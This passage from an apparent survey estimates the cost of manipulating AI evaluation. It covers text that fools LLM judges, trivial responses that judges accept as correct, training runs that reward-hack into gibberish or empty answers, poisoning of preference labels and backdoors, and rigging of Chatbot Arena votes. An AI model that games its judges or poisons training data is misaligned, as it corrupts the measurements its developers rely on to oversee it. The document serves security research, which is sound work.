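Judge models have a different weakness, because they receive the response as part of a longer text that also contains their instructions. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) exploited this with "null models", programs that return the same text whatever the question. Careful human judges would give such a program a win rate of zero. The attacker could query the judge, a 2023 version of GPT-4, but did not have its weights or the test questions.

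Texts containing self-praise or a request for a good grade won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares each response with one from a reference model. The researchers then wrote a text by hand that imitated the layout of the judge's evaluation form, which led the judge to misread what it was comparing. They improved this text by random search, repeatedly altering a few tokens, querying the judge on several public questions and keeping the change if it made the judge more likely to favour the null model.

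| Benchmark | Test questions | Judge queries in the search | Handwritten text alone | After search | Best verified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate) | 805 | 3,840 | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 500 | 768 | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 80 | 256 | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Each query count is the number of search steps times the number of public questions per step. The count doubles if the search queried the judge with the two answers in both orders. At an assumed 2 cents a query, even 7,680 queries would cost about $154. On AlpacaEval, the handwritten text beat the best verified model without any search, so the attack mainly took the researchers' own time, which they didn't report. AlpacaEval's correction for long answers raised the handwritten text's win rate from 59.5% to 76.8% because the text was short.

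The handwritten text alone won 2.9% of comparisons judged by an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 0.4% of those judged by a 70-billion-parameter one. After a search of about 65,000 queries, the win rate was 95% with both judges. An evaluator who had tried only the handwritten text would have concluded that these judges were safe. The search ran for a fixed number of steps, so fewer queries might also have worked.

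Keeping the evaluation form secret added little protection. Zheng and colleagues ran the search on paraphrased versions of the form, and the result still had a 92.1% win rate on the original with the smaller Llama judge. A filter for improbable text missed the handwritten response when they set it loosely enough to pass all of the reference model's answers.

### Inputs that need no search

An attacker can fool some judges without any search. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested judges that compare a response with a stored correct answer and return yes or no. They submitted ten trivial responses, including a blank space, single punctuation marks and stock phrases that usually open a worked solution. None contains an answer, so every acceptance is an error. An attacker can try all ten on a question with ten submissions, or pick one without seeing any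 scores.

| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Trivial responses accepted, average | Highest rate for one response on one dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Multi-sub RM, a dedicated verifier | 95.0% | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |

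These rates depend on both the model and how the operator uses it. When Zhao and colleagues left the question out of the prompt and showed Qwen2.5-72B only the response and the stored answer, its acceptance rate on school arithmetic fell from 87.6% to zero. On a dataset of broader reasoning questions, the same change lowered the rate only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Asking the judge to reason before each verdict and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's overall rate to 50.9%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge's rate from 12.6% to 40.4%.

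Reward models can also change their rankings after harmless edits. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) took pairs of responses from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, and rewrote them in 28 ways that should leave the better response ahead, including paraphrases, typing errors and changes of format. None of the rewrites came from a search for a model's weaknesses. Accuracy still fell substantially for all kinds of reward model tested, in many cases to below chance. One cause was a flaw in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, where every correct solution presents the final answer in one format and every incorrect solution uses another. Swapping the two formats lowered accuracy from more than 95% to as little as 73%, so some reward models had been scoring the format along with the mathematics.

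An outsider can use only some of these rewrites as attacks, because others either change the prompt or require knowing which response is better. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that paraphrases written by a model may not preserve the meaning exactly. They expect attacks tailored to a particular reward model to do more damage.

### Benchmark accuracy and manipulation cost

The reward model that Zhang and colleagues attacked could still lead its benchmark, because a test on ordinary responses can easily miss the one flaw an attacker needs. If a flaw affects one in a million such responses, the chance that at least one response in RewardBench's 2,985 pairs reveals it is about 0.6%.

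Judges in the table with similar accuracy can differ widely in how often they accept trivial responses. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o are almost equally accurate on VerifyBench, a benchmark for judges that work from stored answers, yet Qwen2.5-72B accepts trivial responses more than four times as often. Claude 4 Sonnet and the dedicated verifier have the same accuracy, but their acceptance rates differ by a factor of 11. A low acceptance rate isn't enough to show that a judge is good, either. The smallest Qwen judge, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepts the fewest trivial responses in its family but agrees with human judges only slightly more often than chance.

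Rankings of reward models are equally fragile. The most accurate of the seven conventional reward models that Wu and colleagues tested lost first place after 18 of the 28 rewrites. They also trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. On difficult chat questions, its accuracy on the original pairs was 66.4%, compared with 70.6% for a normally trained model, but the rewrites lowered its accuracy by 8.7 points, compared with 16.6 for the normal model. When each of these two models selected the best of 64 responses, a separate judge preferred the selections of the paraphrase-trained model, despite its lower accuracy on the original pairs.

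Newer scorers don't reliably resist these attacks. GPT-o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet accepted trivial responses less often on average than GPT-4o, but Claude's highest rate exceeded GPT-4o's. The two Skywork reward models that Zhang and colleagues attacked came out in 2025, after the null-model study. These results don't cover scorers released in 2026, but trying trivial responses on a new scorer takes very little effort. Judges that Zhao and colleagues had retrained on similar examples accepted almost no trivial responses, though this is little evidence of resistance to other kinds of attack.

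### Whether ordinary training finds these outputs

A developer might object that none of this matters for training, because a trained model stays close to a starting model that writes sensible text. We can test the objection by asking how much KL divergence the strange outputs need. Let $q$ be the starting model's probability of writing any response from a family that fools the scorer, and $p$ the trained model's probability of doing so. Then

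$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \ge p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

Suppose a model's probability of writing a suitable piece of long gibberish is $e^{-1000}$ before training. Writing it half the time would require a KL divergence of at least 499 nats from the original model, and writing it 1% of the time would require at least 9.9. Training could also reinforce the gibberish only after the model had produced it, which would practically never happen. The replacement table in the attack by Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by turning every response into gibberish from the start. They also trained without a KL penalty. Their result therefore doesn't imply that an ordinary training run would end in the same kind of text, and a KL penalty makes that even less likely.

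The objection is much weaker for short, trivial outputs. If the starting model produces a stock phrase alone once in 10,000 responses, producing it half the time requires a KL divergence of 3.9 nats, and producing it every time requires 9.2. A training run that samples 80,000 responses would include it about eight times. Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. The model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, its KL divergence surged, and the judge kept accepting empty openings as correct answers.

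Gibberish can also appear gradually. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) describes a model trained on mathematics problems against an ordinary judge. By step 167 the model was writing gibberish that the judge marked as correct, and from step 169 it produced empty responses that also earned full reward. Not all developers penalise KL divergence. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a library for training language models, sets the penalty to zero in its recipe for reproducing the published method GSPO.

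A developer who prevents gibberish can still end up with fluent answers that the scorer overrates. *Reward Under Attack* trained models to raise their scores from process reward models. The text remained natural and the scores became almost perfect, but less than 4% of the mathematics was right. The failure was subtler in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, where judges that graded against a list of criteria preferred the trained model, but judges without the list preferred the model from before training. Training had made the answers more complete but less factually correct and less concise. A KL penalty offers little protection against such answers, because the starting model already writes plausible wrong answers often enough for training to reinforce them.

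## Estimating how many preference labels an attacker must corrupt

A malicious labeller can create a flaw in a reward model by giving false labels during training, rather than searching for an existing flaw. The measure of effort is the number of labels the attacker must corrupt. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that an attacker has no preference labels to corrupt when a training run scores answers only by fixed rules, such as matching a stored solution.

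An attacker can flip labels, which reverses the recorded choice in existing comparisons, or insert new comparisons. Inserting comparisons also lets the attacker write the responses, and so train the reward model on text that no honest comparison contains. Paid labellers can usually only flip labels, while contributors to a public dataset may be able to insert comparisons. The number of labels an attacker must corrupt also depends on whether the goal is a general shift, such as longer answers to every question, or a backdoor, which changes the model's behaviour only when a prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular word.

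### Flipping labels to lengthen answers

In *RLHFPoison*, an early attack, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) flipped 5% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of about 330,000 comparisons that labellers had judged for harmlessness. They wanted to make a Llama model with 7 billion parameters write longer answers. From the comparisons in which the shorter response had won, they kept those where a clean reward model gave the two responses nearly equal scores, so that the flips would do little damage to safety training. They then flipped the ones with the largest difference in length.

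Selected flips lengthened the average answer from 63 to 86 tokens, and 73% of answers were longer than those of a model trained on honest labels. Randomly flipping comparisons that the shorter response had won brought that share to only 57%. Random flips also raised the rate of harmful answers from 7.4% to 13.7%, compared with 9.9% for the selected flips. With only 1% of the labels flipped, selected flips no longer beat random ones on both measures.

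The 5% attack flipped about 16,500 labels. This is only an upper bound on the number needed, and there is a general reason to expect that fewer would be enough.

### The cheapest labels for a given reward model

In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) showed how to calculate the smallest change in labels that produces a chosen reward model. Their reward model scores each response with a weighted sum of $n$ features, which are numbers that a language model computes from the text. Training adjusts only the weights.

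The attacker needs a target reward function, which determines the behaviour that RLHF will reinforce, and a crude attack, which is any set of labels that would train that function. The crude attack can come from an existing method, such as the length attack, and can use more corrupted labels than necessary.

For comparison $i$, let $\theta_i$ be the honest probability that a labeller prefers the first response, and let $\delta_i$ be the crude attack's change to it. The attack costs $\sum_i |\delta_i|$, so reversing a label that was certain costs 1. Let $\phi_i$ be the first response's features minus the second's. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest at the weights $w$ for which

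$$\sum_i \phi_i\, \sigma(w \cdot \phi_i) = \sum_i \phi_i\, \theta_i, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This is one equation for each feature, and the labels appear only on the right. Two sets of labels with the same $n$ sums therefore train the same reward model, and the attacker can look for the set closest to the honest labels. Writing $\zeta_i$ for the cheaper change, the problem is to

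$$\text{minimise } \sum_i |\zeta_i| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \phi_i \zeta_i = \sum_i \phi_i \delta_i, \quad 0 \le \theta_i + \zeta_i \le 1.$$

Splitting each $\zeta_i$ into an increase and a decrease turns this into a linear program, which standard software can solve.

A reward model whose only feature is length is trained on four comparisons in which the first response is always 100 words longer than the second. The uncorrupted probabilities that people prefer the longer response are 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. They average 0.5, so the reward model learns no preference about length. A crude attack changes them to 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7, a total change of 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.0. This raises the average to 0.6, and the reward model predicts that people prefer the longer response 60% of the time.

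Because the length difference is the same in all four comparisons, the reward model depends only on the sum of the probabilities. The attacker can get the same reward model by raising only the third probability, from 0.1 to 0.5, for a total change of 0.4. If ten people label each comparison, this attack requires flipping four of the 40 labels, while the crude attack requires flipping 20.

Kusaka and colleagues also give bounds that don't require solving the program. Let $p$ be the part of the crude change that the reward model can register, which is the closest approximation to $\delta$ that a weighted sum of the features can give. The minimum cost lies between

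$$\frac{\sum_i p_i^2}{\max_i |p_i|} \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_i |p_i|.$$

The upper bound holds because $p$ gives the same sums as $\delta$ and so trains the same reward model. (If $p$ pushes a probability below 0 or above 1, the upper bound comes from a mixture of $p$ and $\delta$, and never exceeds the cost of the crude attack.) For the lower bound, any change $\zeta$ with the right sums satisfies $\sum_i \zeta_i p_i = \sum_i p_i^2$, and the left-hand side is at most $\max_i|p_i|$ times the cost of $\zeta$. In the example, $p$ is 0.1 for every comparison, so the lower bound is 0.04/0.1 = 0.4, which equals the upper bound.

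The reduction in label changes is largest when the reward model has few features and the dataset has many comparisons, because most of what a crude attack changes has no effect on the $n$ sums. Suppose the attack flips a share $f$ of $N$ labels for reasons unrelated to the features. On average, $p$ keeps only $n/N$ of the squared length of $\delta$. The total label change under $p$ is then roughly $0.8\sqrt{nfN}$, compared with $fN$ for the crude attack. With 10% of labels flipped, $p$ requires less change once there are more than about six comparisons per feature. In simulations with random features, Kusaka and colleagues found that the required change began to fall at about five. Extra features add sums that the attacker has to match, so they can increase the change needed to reach a given target but can't reduce it.

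### What the theory leaves out

The linear program assumes that the attacker knows the whole dataset and the features, and can set each probability to any value. A comparison with one label allows only 0 or 1, so in practice the attacker has to round the solution. The program also assumes that training finds the exact optimum and never alters the features.

DPO and most reward-model training change the features. In the worst case for the developer, the model could learn a single feature equal to the target reward, and the attacker would have to match only one sum, as in the length example. Kusaka and colleagues use this case for a lower bound on the number of labels an attacker must corrupt when features can change, but consider it too conservative to describe real attacks.

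The program finds the smallest number of labels an attacker must corrupt to produce one exact reward function. But an attacker who just wants longer answers would accept many other reward functions, and some of those may require fewer corrupted labels. The result is therefore an upper bound on the manipulation cost $C(d)$, even under ideal assumptions.

To test how well their method works in practice, Kusaka and colleagues applied it to the length attack, starting from 5% of labels flipped. They used the models' initial features, then trained each full model with DPO. In the table, lengthening is the average increase in answer length compared with a model trained on honest labels.

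| Dataset and model | Flips, original attack | Flips, cheaper version | Lengthening, original | Lengthening, cheaper version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 3,700 | 3,200 | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 3,700 | 3,300 | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 3,700 | 3,400 | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 8,000 | 5,600 | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 8,000 | 5,600 | 108% | 87% |
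| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 8,000 | 6,400 | 163% | 127% |

The method reduced the number of flips needed by between 8% and 30%. The reduction was larger on HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 comparisons, than on PKU-SafeRLHF, which has 73,907 (Kusaka and colleagues used a smaller set than the 2023 attack did). There was no reduction on a third dataset, which had about 3,060 training comparisons, fewer than the number of features in any of the models. For Llama-2-7b on HH-RLHF, the rough calculation above predicts a 43% reduction, but the actual reduction was 30%. One likely reason is that an attack on length is related to the features, so more of it affects the model.

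For Phi-3.5-mini on HH-RLHF, the number of flips fell by 30%, but the increase in length also fell by half. The original attack might have matched this weaker effect with 30% fewer flips, so the result isn't good evidence that the same effect can be achieved with fewer flips. The PKU-SafeRLHF results are more convincing, though the reductions in flips are small.

### A lower bound for whole labels

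*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies attackers who can flip only whole labels. It analyses a simplified form of DPO in which the model's preferences depend on a weighted sum of fixed features. Each flip then shifts the gradient of the training loss by a fixed vector, whatever the current weights. The gradient of the honest loss at the attacker's target, $g$, measures how strongly the honest labels would move the model away from that target. The attacker has to find flips whose vectors cancel $g$.

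Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. But a lower bound on its size is simple. If no response's feature vector is longer than 1, a flip shifts the gradient by at most $2\beta$, where $\beta$ is a DPO setting that scales the preferences. An attacker who tolerates a remaining gradient of $\varepsilon$ therefore needs at least

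$$\frac{\|g\| - \varepsilon}{2\beta} \text{ flips.}$$

For example, if $\beta$ is 0.1 and the gradient has length 50, an exact attack needs at least 250 flips, and more if the flips' vectors point in different directions. If no two vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.2, ten flips can shift the gradient at most 5.3 times as far as one flip, instead of ten times. Real datasets contain many similar comparisons, so they probably offer less protection than this.

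Finding the smallest set of labels to flip is NP-hard, but a good approximation may still be possible and would be enough for an attacker. Yang and colleagues took 50 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset based on Reddit votes, and constructed a target that could be reached exactly with seven flips. A greedy search, which picks one flip at a time, found all seven in about a ten-thousandth of a second. However, this target was built to have a solution, and many targets have none. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) uses the same search with a fixed number of flips. Because that number may be too small to fully reverse the model's honest preferences, the paper also considers weaker targets, down to a tenth of the full reversal.

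### Choosing the most damaging flips

An attacker who can see the whole dataset can do far more damage with each flipped label. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety comparisons. They identified 32 features related to safety using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. They then flipped the labels of the comparisons that most reinforced those features.

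Flipping about 510 labels this way, or 0.5% of the total, lowered the smaller model's accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions from 92.3% to 83.1%. Flipping 5% at random left that accuracy at 92.8%. Accuracy on ordinary chat questions stayed near 89% after the selected flips, so a developer who checked only those questions would not have noticed the problem.

Later flips achieved less than the first ones. Ten times as many selected flips lowered safety accuracy to 71.8%, a little over twice the damage. An earlier benchmark, PoisonBench, may show a similar pattern. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports PoisonBench's finding that the effect of poisoned preference data grows log-linearly with its share. If that means each doubling of the share adds the same amount, an attacker can cause a small shift with few corrupted labels,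 but the number needed rises quickly for larger shifts.

A single labeller can flip only the comparisons they are given. Someone who labels a random 5% of the dataset would see only about 25 of the 510 best comparisons to flip, and would have to use weaker flips for the rest. The attack by Shi and colleagues also requires a reward model already trained on the same data. Their figure of 510 is therefore an upper bound on the flips needed by an attacker who controls the whole dataset, and an ordinary labeller would probably need more.

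### Inserting comparisons

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) inserted comparisons to make a model mention a chosen company, group or organisation favourably or unfavourably. They added 3,500 comparisons to Stanford Human Preferences (1% of its original size) and 2,000 to a part of HH-RLHF (4.6%). A language model wrote the responses by editing good existing ones, which made them hard to detect. The researchers then trained an 11-billion-parameter model in three rounds, each time on whichever of 32 responses the poisoned reward model scored highest.

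The attack succeeded in 18 of 24 cases, where success meant that the wanted mentions became more frequent and appeared for at least 10% of prompts. In ten of the 12 cases seeking favourable mentions, they appeared for at least 95% of prompts. Unfavourable mentions were harder to produce, and in five cases they appeared for 3% of prompts or fewer. The poisoned reward models were as accurate as clean ones on unpoisoned comparisons, so a developer would have to check the labels to find the attack.

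These counts understate what the attacker did, because Baumgärtner and colleagues also added the favourable or unfavourable responses to the examples that the language model imitated before reinforcement learning. They estimate that corrupting the reward model's data alone would probably work only if the clean language model already produced the mentions the attacker wanted in more than 5.3% of its responses.

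Under DPO, too, a model can learn the false preferences without reliably producing the behaviour the attacker wants. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports DPO runs in which 10% of the HH-RLHF comparisons were poisoned to favour a response with a negative stance towards AI. After training, two models preferred the attacker's response in 98.7% and 99.6% of the poisoned comparisons, up from 6.5% and 1.3%. On new prompts, the attack's success rate rose but remained limited. This may be because DPO can make the preferred response more likely relative to the other without making it likely overall.

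### Backdoors

Wang, Wu and colleagues also tried a backdoor version of their length attack, in which the trigger was a question beginning with "How". The poisoned model gave longer answers than the clean one to 70% of questions with the trigger and 54% of those without it, so the effect wasn't confined to questions with the trigger. In the same year, Rando and Tramèr added a secret word to prompts and changed the labels to favour harmful answers.

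Later attacks corrupted smaller shares of the data. Shi and colleagues cite 2024 work in which Pathmanathan and colleagues planted backdoors through DPO with 0.5% of the data, and a study in which Wu and colleagues manipulated reward models by flipping 0.3% of labels. The goals and models differ too much for these figures to show a trend.

### Whether the cost grows with the dataset

All these results are shares of a dataset, but a developer who plans to collect more comparisons needs to know whether an attacker would then have to corrupt more labels.

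| Attack | Comparisons in the dataset | Corrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RLHFPoison*, longer answers | 330,000 | 16,500 flipped | 5% |
| Kusaka and colleagues, longer answers | 160,800 | 5,600 to 6,400 flipped | 3.5% to 4% |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, chosen mentions | 349,000 | 3,500 inserted | 1% |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, chosen mentions | 44,000 | 2,000 inserted | 4.6% |
| Shi and colleagues, lower safety accuracy | 102,000 | 510 flipped | 0.5% |

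The table isn't enough to answer the question because the attacks differ in more than dataset size. Even the two attacks by Baumgärtner and colleagues used different mixtures of inserted comparisons.

For a general shift, theory suggests that the amount of corruption needed grows in proportion to the dataset. If the length example had eight comparisons instead of four, with the same honest probabilities repeated, raising the average from 0.5 to 0.6 would require changing the probabilities by a total of 0.8 instead of 0.4. The bound for whole labels grows similarly because $g$ is a sum over all comparisons, so doubling the dataset with similar comparisons roughly doubles $g$. Yang and colleagues report that Nika and colleagues proved a similar result in 2025 for inserted comparisons.

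The number of labels an attacker must corrupt to plant a backdoor need not grow with the dataset if the trigger never occurs in honest data. If a feature is zero unless the trigger is present, honest comparisons add nothing to that feature's sum, however many there are. In this simple model, the attack depends on the number of poisoned comparisons, not their share of the data. A common word such as "How" gives the attacker less of an advantage, because honest comparisons that contain it counteract the false ones.

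The best evidence that an attacker needs a fixed number of corrupted examples comes from other kinds of training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Inserting 250 documents, but not 100, was enough to make any of the models write gibberish after a trigger, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

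The researchers found much the same when they fine-tuned models on example answers to make them comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The added clean examples were harmless instructions, which did little to counteract the backdoor.

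None of these experiments used preference comparisons. Souly and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of backdoor attacks on later stages of training, including preference learning, and found none that examined how success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data. Some preference experiments vary the poisoned share at one dataset size, but this also changes the count, so they can't separate the two effects. A direct test would insert the same 500 poisoned comparisons into datasets of 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million honest ones. If the attack succeeded equally often in all three, success would depend on the count rather than the share.

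In large datasets, poisoning a fixed percentage of the comparisons takes far more labels than poisoning a fixed number. With 1 million comparisons, a backdoor that needs 0.5% of the data would take 5,000 poisoned comparisons. If a fixed count of 250 carried over from pretraining, the backdoor would take only those 250.

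## Estimating how many false votes move a leaderboard

Voting leaderboards also rank models by preference labels, which anyone can supply. A dishonest voter is at a disadvantage compared with a dishonest annotator because the site picks the two models and hides their names until after the vote. The number of false votes therefore understates the attacker's work, since they must also go through many comparisons that don't involve the model they want to help.

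### How votes become ranks

The best-known voting leaderboard is Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena. Visitors compare answers from two randomly paired models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Arena fits Bradley-Terry ratings to all the votes, on a scale where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A 100-point lead gives a 64% chance of winning, and a 10-point lead gives 51.4%.

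We can roughly estimate how many false votes a given rise takes by ignoring ties and treating all opponents as one average opponent with a fixed rating. A model with $W$ wins and $L$ losses is then $174 \ln(W/L)$ points above that opponent, where 174 is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10. Adding $k$ false wins raises the rating by $\Delta = 174\ln\frac{W+k}{W}$, so

$$k = W\left(e^{\Delta/174} - 1\right).$$

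Raising a model's rating by 10 points takes about 6% more wins. For a model that has won 12,000 of 20,000 battles, that is about 710 false votes. Lowering its rating by 10 points takes about 6% more losses, or about 470 false votes, so pushing a strong model down takes fewer false votes than pushing it up. The number of false votes needed grows in proportion to the votes a model already has.

### Votes and interactions

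An attacker must recognise the target model's anonymous answers before voting on them, and this was feasible in tests. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) then used a simulation based on 1,670,250 historical votes to estimate how large an attack must be to change a model's rank. When the simulated attacker recognised the target, it voted for that model (or against it, to lower its rank). Otherwise it abstained. An interaction is any prompt the attacker submits, whether or not a vote follows.

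| Change in rank | Votes the model already had | False votes | Interactions | Interactions per false vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 | 65 |
| 3 to 1 | 77,509 | 1,668 | 110,000 | 66 |
| 4 to 1 | 19,307 | 1,880 | 120,000 | 64 |
| 5 to 1 | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 | 66 |
| 1 to 2 | 14,514 | 557 | 35,000 | 63 |
| 129 to 125 | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 | 63 |

The ratio of about 65 interactions per vote comes from the random pairing. With 129 models and two in each battle, a given model appears once in 64.5 battles on average. To move a model from second to first, an attacker needs seven accounts if the operator limits each visitor to 100 votes, and 450 if the limit is 100 interactions.

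The vote counts are probably too low, however. Huang and colleagues assumed that the attacker is wrong 5% of the time about whether the target model is in a battle. In the attack that moved a model from second to first, about 44,300 battles didn't include the target, so the attacker would have wrongly recognised it in about 2,200 of them. The published count of 696 votes matches the number of battles in which the target appeared, so it seems to leave out these mistaken votes. With them included, an operator looking for the attack would have about 2,900 votes to find.

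### Voting on battles without the target

An attacker can also use battles that don't include the target model, because Bradley-Terry ratings depend on one another. A vote against the model ranked just above the target narrows the gap between them. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated attackers who chose every vote to narrow that gap. The simulations used about 1.7 million historical votes and six target models, which started at an average rank of 92.

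| Interactions | Places gained, voting only on the target's battles | Places gained, voting on all battles |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 6 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 13 | 22 |

The middle column is for an attacker who doesn't vote when the target model is absent. Across four versions of this target-only attack, 20,000 interactions raised the target by an average of about 4 places.

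Min and colleagues count every interaction as a vote, so we can't compare their figures directly with the 696 votes above. To gain five places, the abstaining attacker needed 20,000 interactions but would have voted in only about 310 of them. The attacker who used all battles needed 5,000 interactions and cast up to 5,000 votes. The second strategy is better for the attacker if the operator restricts interactions, but it leaves up to 16 times as many false votes for the operator to examine.

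Gains were much smaller near the top of the leaderboard. Across 22 other models, many of them highly ranked, 20,000 interactions raised the target model by an average of 2 places when votes were cast in all battles and 1 place when they were cast only in the target's battles. GPT-4o rose from third to second under one version of the all-battles strategy, whereas Huang and colleagues needed 60,000 interactions for the same move. Min and colleagues assumed perfect model recognition, which accounts for some of the difference. GPT-4o mini stayed in fourth place under every strategy.

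Showing a model less often doesn't stop the all-battles attack from raising its rank. In a test where the target model never appeared, its rank still rose by five or six places.

### When the top models are nearly tied

Very few votes may separate two models. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing two genuine votes, 0.003% of a Chatbot Arena dataset, changed the top model from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the new leader had lost to a much weaker model.

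Unexpected results change a rating the most. Suppose the leader had a 90% chance of winning each of the two battles it lost. Removing one of those losses takes away 0.9 expected wins and no actual wins, which raises the rating about as much as adding nine wins against the same opponent. An outsider can't delete other people's votes, but could have matched the effect of removing both losses by adding about four false wins against opponents as strong as the leader.

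Very few false votes can put a model in first place if the existing votes haven't clearly established which model is better, but those false votes barely change its rating. With 20,000 battles and a 60% win rate, sampling error alone gives a rating a standard error of about 2.5 points. Reporting models as tied when the votes don't clearly separate them removes the targets that require the fewest false votes.

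Voters can also influence the result through the questions they ask. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) tested strategic voting, strategic prompting and strategic nomination (choosing which models enter), and found that rankings based on Arena data were vulnerable to all three. Its dataset was smaller than the full leaderboard. Larger leaderboards should require more false votes, according to both the paper and the formula above.

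### Arena's votes and defences in 2026

The leaderboard is much larger now than it was at the time of these simulations. MessengerBot's *Chatbot Arena Explained* (2026), a commercial guide, reports 5,781,909 votes and 339 models on Arena's text leaderboard on April 11, 2026. Botnation's *Chatbot Arena (LMArena)* (2026), also a commercial guide, reports more than 7 million votes and over 360 models, though its figures may cover more than the text leaderboard.

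The April figures imply an average of about 34,000 battles per model, compared with 26,000 in the historical data. If a model won 60% of its battles, raising its rating by 10 points would take about 1,200 false votes. Under uniform pairing of 339 models, each useful vote would take 170 interactions, so the attack would need about 204,000. But Arena shows the best models more often, so manipulation takes the fewest interactions for the models whose ranks attract the most attention. If the target appeared in one battle in 20, the attack would need only 24,000 interactions.

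Moving a new model's score takes even fewer false votes, because the model has few votes to begin with. Developers may test several variants privately before a release. LMArena sets a minimum of 1,000 votes for an anonymous test in its *Leaderboard Policy*, and notes that most take more. For a model with 600 wins in 1,000 battles, about 36 false votes would add 10 points. A developer could recognise its own unreleased model, which an outsider would struggle to do. Arena marks the score of a newly released model as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. Arena (2026) also removes a model if the provider withdraws access within 30 days, under its policy of April 2026. These rules limit how long a false rating lasts, but they don't undo the publicity it has already brought.

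Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and detection of malicious users when Huang and colleagues began working with its developers in 2024. It also discarded votes on answers that revealed a model's name. By January 2025 it was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test to tell people from programs. Its developers said at the time that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. Neither simulation included all these defences, so a real attack would probably cost more than an estimate based on their vote counts.

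### Turning votes into money

Huang and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack as

$$C = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}.$$

$N$ is the number of actions, $m$ is the number each account may take, and $c_{\text{account}}$ and $c_{\text{action}}$ are the prices of one account and one action. The last term is the cost of learning to recognise the target, which they estimate at no more than $440. Without defences, one account is enough and actions cost almost nothing, so the attack costs about $440.

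The table below applies the formula to their counts. It assumes $3 per account, which *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) estimates is the monthly price of a phone-verified account on the social network X. The limits are invented, because Huang and colleagues don't give Arena's real ones.

| Defence | Rank 2 to 1 | Rank 5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $440 | $440 |
| 100 votes per account | $461 | $536 |
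| 100 interactions per account per day, attack lasting 30 days | $485 | $647 |
| 100 interactions per account in total | $1,790 | $6,620 |
| 10 interactions per account in total | $13,940 | $62,240 |
| A new prompt for every interaction, at $2.20 each | $99,000 | $453,200 |

A daily limit adds little to the cost of an attack, because a patient attacker can reuse the same 15 accounts for a month. A total limit of 10 interactions per account would raise the cost far more, but would also stop the most active volunteers. Users in the historical data cast an average of 3.5 votes, and some cast many more.

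The largest figures in the table are the least reliable. Huang and colleagues arrive at $2.20 by assuming that the attacker must collect responses from about 30 models for every new prompt. In tests by Min and colleagues, the attacker could also recognize models on prompts for which it had not collected responses beforehand. An attacker who can do this avoids most of the $99,000.

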